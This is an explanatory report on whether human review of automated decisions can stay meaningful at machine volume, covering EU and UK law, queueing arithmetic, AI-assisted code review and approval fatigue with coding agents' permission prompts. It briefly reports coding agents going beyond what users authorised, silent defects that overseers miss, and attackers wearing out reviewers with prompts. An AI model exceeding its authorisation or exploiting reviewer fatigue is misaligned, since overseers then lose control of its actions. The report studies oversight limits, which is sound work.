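# The limits of human review when AI decisions arrive at machine volume

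## What is meaningful human review, and where does the law require it?

Human review means that a person examines a decision that a machine has made or recommended and can change it. Banks, welfare offices, employers and online platforms rely on it when they use software to sort people or their claims, and a growing body of law treats it as a safeguard. But software settles a case in a fraction of a second, while a person may need minutes or hours to check it properly. When there are more cases than reviewers have time to check, people go on clicking "approve", and it becomes hard to tell whether they have reviewed anything. Regulators and courts use the word "meaningful" to distinguish real review from nominal review. A reasonable working definition is that review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them.

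### Where a person can enter

In an imaginary case, a woman applies online for housing benefit. The agency's software compares the income on her form with her tax record, finds a mismatch and proposes a refusal. A person can become involved at several points in this process.

An agency may require a caseworker to approve every refusal before it takes effect, which is usually called having a human *in the loop*. It could instead send refusals automatically while a supervisor monitors them and can stop a letter, or the whole system, if something looks odd. This is called having a human *on the loop*. Having too few people in the loop creates a visible backlog, whereas with too few on the loop, the letters keep going out without enough supervision.

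Once the refusal arrives, the claimant can appeal. An appeal brings a person to exactly the decision that someone thinks is wrong, which is efficient, but it depends on the claimant understanding the letter and having the energy to fight it. Lastly, an auditor can pull a few thousand refusals and look for patterns, and might find that the software keeps comparing this year's income with last year's tax record. This is review *over the loop*. Our claimant's own file may never come up, though the auditor can get the faulty rule changed for everybody. (Usage is not settled, and some writers say "over the loop" for the live supervisor too.)

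### Four rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose the agency's software decides 10,000 claims in a month and gets 500 wrong. The *error rate*, the share of all decisions that are wrong whether or not anyone contests them, is 5%.

Caseworkers look at every decision and change 300. The *override rate*, the share of machine decisions that reviewers change, is 3%. Of those 300 changes, 200 correct a mistake and 100 make a correct decision wrong. The caseworkers catch 200 of the 500 errors, so the *catch rate*, the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer notices and corrects, is 40%. After review, 400 decisions are wrong, including 300 that the caseworkers missed and 100 that they introduced.

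Then 100 claimants appeal, and the appeal body changes 60 of the decisions. The *reversal rate*, the share of appealed decisions that are changed, is 60%.

Outsiders usually see only the override rate and the reversal rate, which an agency can read straight from its records, but neither measures how many decisions are wrong. Treating the 60% reversal rate as the agency's error rate would overstate the problem fifteenfold, since 4% of its decisions were wrong when the appeals began. Treating the 3% override rate as the share of machine mistakes would understate that share. Even if all 60 reversals were right, 340 wrong decisions still stand. Some of those are claims that the agency should not have paid, and people don't appeal decisions to pay them.

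The catch rate is the most important number for judging reviewers, and it takes the most work to measure. Someone has to independently determine which decisions were wrong, usually by carefully re-examining a random sample and comparing the results with what the reviewers did.

### What review is for

Most people think of human review as a way to correct errors, and the rates above describe error correction. Review also has other purposes, and it can do well at one while failing at another.

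Review also gives the affected person a hearing. Our claimant may know that the tax record still lists a job she lost in March, which a caseworker cannot learn from the file alone. A second computer program might well catch more errors than a tired caseworker, but nobody would have listened to the claimant. European data protection law protects this interest directly by giving people a right to express their point of view and contest the decision, and American due process doctrine protects much the same interest.

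Human review also assigns responsibility, because a signature means that a named person answers for the refusal. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure and so protects the system, as a car's crumple zone protects its passengers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the same warning in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS says investigators should first ask why the controller faced an unmanageable load of alerts, and then why the controller failed to act. When a caseworker has ninety seconds per file, a signature makes them responsible only on paper, because the people who set the caseload had more control over the outcome.

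Finally, an institution can learn about its own faults from review. Correcting one refusal helps one claimant, but if the caseworker also records the reason and somebody reads the recorded reasons, the agency can discover that the income comparison is broken. Plenty of reviews teach the agency nothing of this kind. An override without a recorded reason is close to useless for this purpose, and an appeal that the agency settles quietly isn't much better.

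### The EDPS definition and its conditions

The EDPS paper is the most careful recent attempt by a European authority to say what "meaningful" should cover. It expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it is not binding, but it helps show what the binding rules leave out.

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The operator must have proper training and enough authority to override the system. Oversight is meaningful if the operator takes an active part and the system's decisions get better as a result, so a formality or a symbolic gesture does not count. It is "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The definitions of meaningful and effective oversight overlap a good deal.

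This standard is demanding, and slightly odd to apply to a single case. A conscientious caseworker who spends an hour on a file and then agrees with the software has not improved that decision. Improvement shows only across many decisions, so the definition works better as a test of a whole review arrangement than of one reviewer's work on a single case, and applying it takes data that few institutions collect. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone is not enough to judge the officers' review. If the system errs in about one case in twenty and the officers depart from it in just those cases, their review is excellent, but if it errs in one case in five, they are missing most of the errors. The EDPS says only that such high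 agreement raises questions about how independent the officers' judgment was.

For oversight to work at all, the EDPS adopts four necessary conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives operators the means to intervene and override its decisions.
- Operators have access to the information they need to understand and evaluate those decisions.
- Operators have agency, meaning that they really are able to override when they should.
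- Operators have "fitting intentions", that is, they are trying to reduce the risks to the people affected.

A Polish case shows how reviewers can have the means to override a decision (the first condition) without the agency to do so (the third). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers could formally override the category. According to the EDPS, however, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

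There is evidence for the condition about intentions. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, on hiring and lending decisions. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Presumably a reviewer like that could have enough time and authority and still approve a discriminatory refusal.

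The EDPS leaves time out of the list of four and treats it separately, as something organisations should provide. It says reviewers need "appropriate and sufficient" time but, understandably, gives no figure, because the time needed depends on the decision. A person can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows someone driving, but deciding whether it shows a traffic offence takes judgment. Still, the paper doesn't tell a manager whether forty files a day is too many.

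The EDPS also recommends that deployers (the organisations that use the system) presume a decision is automated when operators rely heavily on the system's recommendations, even if a person formally makes the decision. Accepting an output mainly because a computer produced it is *automation bias*, and the EDPS considers a process that depends on it to be in effect automated.

### The GDPR: a ban that turns on the word "solely"

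The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

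The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Under Article 22, a decision therefore falls outside the ban if a human takes part before it is made, and where an exception allows full automation, a human has to be available afterwards to anyone who asks.

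If "solely" were read literally, an organisation could escape the ban by having someone approve every decision without reviewing it. To close this gap, the 2018 version of the joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities says that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These guidelines are not legislation, however, and the article itself does not specify who the human must be or what they must do.

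*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, tested another argument for avoiding the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates for banks the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions. On that view, there was no automated decision.

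The CJEU disagreed, holding that the score is itself the decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient, and the Court concluded from this that the score plays a determining role. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the logic behind the score to the customer, and banks generally don't have the information to explain it themselves.

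The Court classified the score as a decision and noted that a computer alone had produced it. It never examined what anybody at the bank did with the file, so it did not find that the bank employee's review was a sham. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, classifying the score as a decision rests on a factual finding about how banks behave, so the judgment sets no threshold for how closely banks must follow the score. If banks in another country departed from bad scores a quarter of the time, a court there would have to decide for itself whether they still drew on them "strongly". The judgment does establish that a human at the end of the chain does not automatically protect the automated step before it.

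### Uber and the "purely symbolic act"

Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faced the other question, about what the human did. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cut off their income from the platform. Uber described the decisions as final, with no possibility of reactivation, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The drivers argued that a machine had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that one or more people on its Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal.

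The court rejected this defence on 4 April 2023. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody from the company had personally contacted the drivers or heard their side. The court also saw no examples or figures for cases in which the Risk team talked to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and only then decided whether to make the deactivation permanent.

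Two features of this reasoning matter for any institution that relies on reviewers. First, Uber had to prove that the review was real, and a general description of the process was not enough. Second, the court found that evidence of the reviewers' conduct was missing, such as conversations held and cases that went one way or the other. It did not ask how many minutes the Kraków team spent on each file, though a log showing ample time might have helped Uber.

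The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind their deactivations so that they could check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a record from Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, adds that trade secrets could not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions. The ruling was one of three on Uber and its competitor Ola that day, and *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests in all of them. Courts in other countries need not follow the ruling, since it comes from a national appeal court.

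The European Commission has since proposed amendments to the GDPR. Parliament and Council were still negotiating them when a companion package on AI took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Complaints to platforms under the Digital Services Act

Online platforms make far more decisions to remove or restrict posts than people could approve in advance. The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement at the complaint stage rather than before each decision. Users can challenge a removal, restriction or account suspension through the platform's internal complaint system. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

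The phrase "under the supervision of" does not necessarily require a qualified person to read each complaint. On a generous reading, one employee who oversees a system that settles thousands of complaints would satisfy the first half of the sentence. The second half would then raise the same problem with the word "solely" that recurs in the GDPR cases. The Act does not define "appropriately qualified" either. The largest platforms must publish how many people they assign to content moderation, by language, and those people's qualifications. Outsiders can use this information to estimate each moderator's workload, but the Act does not cap it.

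### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Whether awareness does much to reduce automation bias is an empirical question, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure it.

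Article 14 requires a person to check each decision only when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. One could argue that "support" includes enough time. But the next paragraph preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and employers generally consider caseload theirs to organise.

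The European Union's oversight rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include credit scoring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a benefits agency with an old, unchanged system has almost four more years.

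### The United Kingdom's 2025 law

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not otherwise define the contested word "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

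The same Act narrows the general restriction on significant automated decisions to those that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Other automated decisions are lawful if the organisation informs the person, lets her make representations, and provides human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. In most cases, British law therefore moves human review from before the decision to after it, which saves a great deal of reviewing time but makes the protection depend on people coming forward.

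### Minutes, qualifications and caseloads

The United States has no general statute of this type. Its requirements for human review come from due process doctrine and sector rules, such as Medicare's requirement that a clinician approve certain denials of care. The European and British rules compare as follows.

| Rule or ruling | Minimum time per case | Competence of the reviewer | Limit on cases per reviewer |
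|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | None | Not in the article; guidelines expect authority and competence | None |
| SCHUFA judgment (2023) | None | Not addressed | None |
| Amsterdam Uber ruling (2023) | None | No fixed standard; the company has to show real involvement | None |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | None | "Appropriately qualified staff" | None |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None | Competence, training and authority, with support | None; two people per match for remote biometric identification |
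| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | None | Not specified | None |

Leaving these columns empty is defensible, because a fixed number of minutes would be excessive for a trivial case and too short for a hard one, and employers would probably treat any legal minimum as the norm. But it also means an agency can double its reviewers' caseload without exceeding any numerical limit in these laws. A regulator who thinks the reviewers no longer have enough time has to argue from words like "meaningful" and "support", and from whatever records the agency kept of their work.

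## At what volume and speed does it become impossible to review every decision?

None of the laws above sets a number of minutes per case. But when an institution promises to review every case, the average time available for each is its total staff hours for review divided by the number of cases.

### The capacity limit

Call the number of decisions that need review in a given period V, the reviewer time that one decision takes at the proper depth L, and the total reviewer time available in that period C. Reviewers can check everything properly only if

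V × L ≤ C

The notation comes from *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about overloaded patent offices, courts and journals. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, since nobody has measured the three quantities for a real institution. The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The main disagreement is over L, because somebody has to decide what "proper depth" means.

Suppose an institution makes 100,000 decisions a day and a proper check of each takes six minutes. Checking them all takes 10,000 hours a day, which requires 1,250 reviewers working eight hours each without a break. If decisions arrive seven days a week and reviewers work five, the institution needs 1,750 reviewers.

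Now suppose the institution employs 50 reviewers. Together they have 400 hours a day for 100,000 decisions, so they can spend 14.4 seconds on each one, or give 4,000 of them the full six minutes and leave the other 96% unreviewed. The second option also requires a way to choose which 4% to review. The first lets the institution say that a human reviewed every decision, which sounds much better than saying that a human reviewed 4% of them.

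Whether a brief check of every decision catches more errors than a longer check of a sample depends on how a reviewer's success grows with time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of human review, assumes that each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the minute before, so missed errors fall exponentially towards a floor. If a reviewer needs six minutes to find 90% of the errors they could ever find, they would find about 9% by spending 14.4 seconds on every decision. That is a very low catch rate, but it is higher than the 3.6% they would find by spending the same total time on six-minute checks of a random 4% of decisions.

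*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues for a threshold instead. Below some minimum time, a reviewer cannot work out what a decision does and how it might be wrong, and starts relying on substitutes, such as a passed automated test, to approve it. If this is right, the 14.4-second reviews find almost nothing, and the institution would do better to review 4% of decisions carefully. The paper is conceptual and has no data. Still, a threshold seems more plausible for a file that takes a minute just to read, while the smooth curve may fit photographs or short posts better.

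Some evidence suggests that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. This leniency is a problem when the reviewer's job is to approve or reject a machine's proposals.

V can also rise suddenly when software takes over a step that used to need a person, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

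### Delay starts before capacity runs out

The 1,250 reviewers in the example are actually too few, because cases don't arrive at even intervals. Consider a single reviewer who takes six minutes per case on average and can therefore finish ten an hour. If cases arrive at random, the formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use gives the average wait before the reviewer opens a case:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

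Here ρ is the share of capacity in use and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the simplest textbook queue c² is 1, so the middle term is 1 and drops out. Adding the six minutes of review itself gives these averages:

| Cases arriving per hour | Capacity in use | Average time from arrival to finished review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
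| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |
| More than 10 | Over 100% | No stable average; the backlog keeps growing |

Increasing arrivals from 9 to 9.9 cases an hour adds 10% to the work but makes the delay ten times as long. A large team that shares one queue has shorter waits at the same load, but its backlog also grows without end once arrivals exceed capacity. To run at 90% of capacity, an institution would need about 1,390 reviewers rather than 1,250.

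More variation in review times lengthens the wait even when the average stays the same. If nine cases in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 42, the mean is still six minutes, but c² is now 4 and the middle term is 2.5. At nine arrivals an hour, the average wait before review rises from 54 minutes to two and a quarter hours. Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI-assisted work to follow this pattern, with most drafts quick to check and a few containing errors that slip through and come back later as long repairs.

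In their model, when cases are piling up, every minute spent on one file delays all the others, so a rational reviewer checks fewer of the low-risk and medium-risk cases and spends less time on the risky ones. Because reviewers keep pace by reducing L, overload may never show up as a backlog, and a manager who watches only the length of the queue will think the office is coping.

### When the decision cannot wait

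An institution can in principle solve a volume problem by hiring more reviewers, but hiring doesn't solve a speed problem. If a decision takes effect after twenty seconds and the file takes six minutes to read, no reviewer can finish in time, however many there are. Romanchuk and Bondar include this time limit in their definition of capacity, which requires a person to reach a justified understanding of the decision "within the available decision window". In the terms used here, the wait plus L has to fit inside the window.

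In online advertising, for example, software bids for space in auctions that an exchange clears in milliseconds, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. A person can set the budget beforehand and study the spending afterwards, but has no time to approve a bid.

The time available to review a decision is often less fixed than it looks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) draws on reports by Human Rights Watch and Abraham about military officers who approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. The officers mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic of the target and did not examine how the system had classified the person. Events may sometimes have demanded that pace, but *Signals in the Noise* also blames institutions that reward speed over verification. Such an institution can impose a twenty-second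 limit on a decision that could have waited an hour.

Time spent waiting for review also counts toward the deadline. In the simple queue above, with nine arrivals an hour, the reviewer has enough time to do every case, but if each decision had to be final within 30 minutes of arrival, about 61% would be late.

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task in many steps, create problems of both volume and speed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person supervising an agent faces a mass of intermediate plans, tool calls and outputs that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. That person is usually also the user, who has a job to finish and is not a full-time reviewer.

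### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software is the best place to test this, since AI agents produce work fastest there and the tools record who looked at what. Developers submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reads before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, and by then it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

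| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures fit the inequality well. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, but total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number with a human comment rose by about two thirds. The pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer commented about as much as before. He and colleagues indeed found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. Meanwhile, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed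 grew about ninefold.

A reviewer who approves without comment may have read closely and found nothing worth saying. The company also chose to route work to automated reviewers, and it might have done so even if its engineers had had time to spare.

There is also little sign that AI made each review shorter. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merging and attracted about 9% more human comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. He et al. found no difference in rounds, so the evidence is mixed on how the extra effort arises. Even so, a manager who plans for V to rise should probably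 not count on L falling.

### Why the revert rate stayed flat

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, meaning changes that cancel an earlier change, fell slightly across the company. One would expect it to rise if engineers were approving code they had barely read. Engineers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the following week or fortnight than to open a new feature.

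This is evidence that unreviewed code was not breaking the product every week, because somebody would have had to remove code that did. Human reviewers may also never have caught much, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same problems. In either case, the company would have lost little by leaving people out of the review.

The trouble is that reverts, like reversals on appeal, cover only the errors that somebody noticed and acted on. Suppose that engineers merge 1,000 changes, 50 of them are faulty, and they eventually notice and revert 30. Reverts equal 3% of changes, and 20 faults remain. Now triple the volume at the same error rate, and let less careful review reduce the share of faults noticed from 60% to 50%. Engineers revert 75 of the 3,000 changes. The revert rate has fallen to 2.5%, while the number of unnoticed faults has gone from 20 to 75. (The numbers are invented.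 They show that a slightly falling revert rate and a growing stock of hidden faults can go together.)

Some faults are unusually easy to miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault. Nobody reverts code with such a defect until it causes visible damage, which may take longer than the months this dataset covers.

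He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out some harm to it. They add that the company may have applied its AI label to safer changes. Their conclusion seems right. To learn more, the company would have to pay senior engineers to examine a random sample of the changes that nobody read.

### Work that waits, and work that nobody reads

The company kept merging code by reviewing it less. Elsewhere, work seems to get stuck before release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, to compare people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, *commits* (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases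 by only 30%. For interactive agents alone, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it, which means that a team can hardly make up for scarce human effort by generating more code. This is consistent with a limit on how much people can review, but review is only one of the human steps between writing code and releasing it. People also have to test a product and decide whether it is worth launching. The study found more new apps in most of the app marketplaces it covered, yet no increase in total usage, so perhaps much of the extra code was not very useful to anyone. The 741% increase in lines of code may also overstate the increase in new ideas.

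Public code also gives some idea of how much AI-written code gets no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and humans took part in the recorded review of about 16%. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a trace, so the share that humans reviewed is higher by an unknown amount. In an earlier dataset, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that accepted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent closed in a median of 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for those from humans. The faster closing might indicate superficial review, as the paper suggests, or just that people gave Codex small jobs.

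### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Coding agents also ask for approval while they work. Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally stopped to ask before it ran a command or modified a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

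Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how often people catch a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did nothing. Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

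The artificial setting probably made these results worse than they would be in real use, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through fifty prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

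People stop reading prompts in this case because their attention runs out, even when they have enough time. A hundred prompts at ten seconds each take less than 17 minutes of a working day. This loss of attention complicates the inequality, because C then depends partly on V. Naito allows for this by distinguishing a reviewer's maximum capacity from the effective capacity left after fatigue.

Users do push back when the agent asks them less often about something larger. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan offers more to disagree with than a single command, so the two rejection rates aren't strictly comparable, but it looks as though people still exercise judgment when they think the question is worth it. Many have stopped answering the small questions altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips permission checks.

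Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since customers get more done without interruptions. Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier post. It reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and warned that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

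Other vendors have reached similar views about approval prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight of each action as "already showing strain". It reports that Perplexity treats approval fatigue as a core vulnerability and that Microsoft wants people to see only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. It also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attackers will try to tire reviewers with prompts until they approve something harmful.

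### Can hiring, better tools or slower deployment close the gap?

Institutions can raise their review capacity, C, but to keep up they would have to expand it at the same percentage rate as their load. Naito proves that a load growing by a fixed percentage each year always eventually overtakes a staff growing by a fixed number of people each year. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity delays that point by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. The software company in He and colleagues' study increased its pool of reviewers by half in little more than a year and still fell behind.

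But the proof depends on the load continuing to grow, and Naito restricts the argument to fields where anyone can submit as much as they like, such as patents and court filings. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A town, by contrast, has only so many people who might claim housing benefit, so V has a ceiling unless the agency decides to reopen old cases or check everyone monthly. Such an agency may be able to solve the problem entirely by hiring more caseworkers, and it shouldn't call full review impossible when it is only unwilling to pay for them.

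Hiring also helps only if the new people can settle the hard cases. Bartolucci and Vivo define C as the time of the people who can do this, often a few senior specialists, and an agency cannot train more of them in a month.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI help relieves an overloaded office only if it handles a large enough share of the cases, and if the time to review its output plus the expected time to repair errors that escape review is less than a person would need to do the case unaided. Say a caseworker needs six minutes to decide a claim from scratch and four minutes to check an AI draft. If one draft in ten contains an error that gets past the check and later takes half an hour to fix, each claim takes an average of seven minutes, and the office is worse off with the tool. If only one in fifty does, the average is 4.6 minutes and the tool saves time.

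Romanchuk and Bondar are more pessimistic. They argue that adding automated checks gives a hurried reviewer more green ticks to rely on and so less reason to open the file. That may well happen, but it's an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the limits on review capacity alone. A tool that finds the one relevant page in a long file reduces the time an honest review takes.

Improving the underlying system can also reduce how many decisions need human review, and the reduction can be large even when accuracy barely changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 100,000 decisions a day, that difference is 9,600 reviews a day.

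Finally, an institution can go slower. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of autonomous decisions to match what supervisors can handle, and many organisations already do something similar. A study of 86 deployed agent systems, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites, found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Delay widens the decision window, and a lower V brings the load back under C, whether the institution slows its own software or limits what others may submit.

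The software company's figures give a rough idea of how much output it would have lost by keeping its earlier standard of review. With one and a half times as many reviewers, and the same reviewing time per pull request as in early 2025, it could have handled about one and a half times the old volume, which is half of what it actually merged. A company with competitors will not readily give up half its output to preserve a standard under which, even at the start, only 39% of changes received a written comment. A benefits office has no competitors, but its claimants need the money, and they would wait longer for it if the office held back decisions until someone could read them properly.

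## How well do people check a machine that is usually right?

Suppose the caseworkers at a benefits office have enough time to review every file. Their software proposes 10,000 denials, of which 2%, or 200, are wrong. If the caseworkers catch 30% of these errors, they correct 60 and miss 140.

Whether 30% is realistic depends on how people behave when they check a machine that is nearly always right. In this office, the machine is right on 49 files out of 50. Psychologists have studied jobs like this since the 1940s, but mostly with radar operators, pilots, airport screeners and radiologists, so applying their results to caseworkers takes some guesswork.

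### Attention over a long watch

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep noticing occasional signals over a long period. In the classic 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed a larger share of the jumps after the first half hour than during it.

A supervisor on the loop, watching decisions stream past, has much the same job as Mackworth's volunteers, but a caseworker can keep a file open until she decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction for radiology, where a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on, unlike the brief signals used in vigilance experiments. The classic decline in vigilance may therefore not apply to people who read files at their own pace.

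Their minds can still wander, though. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the task or about something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and they also took longer to decide that there was no T. (An office that logs the minutes its caseworkers spend on each file might mistake daydreaming for care.)

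The group with rare targets missed a larger share of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained most of that difference. Participants reported their own mind wandering, and researchers can't assign anyone to daydream, so boredom or tiredness may account for some of the link.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

Dewis and colleagues were trying to explain a finding from 2005. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had given people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did. Psychologists call this rise in misses when targets are rare the *low-prevalence effect*.

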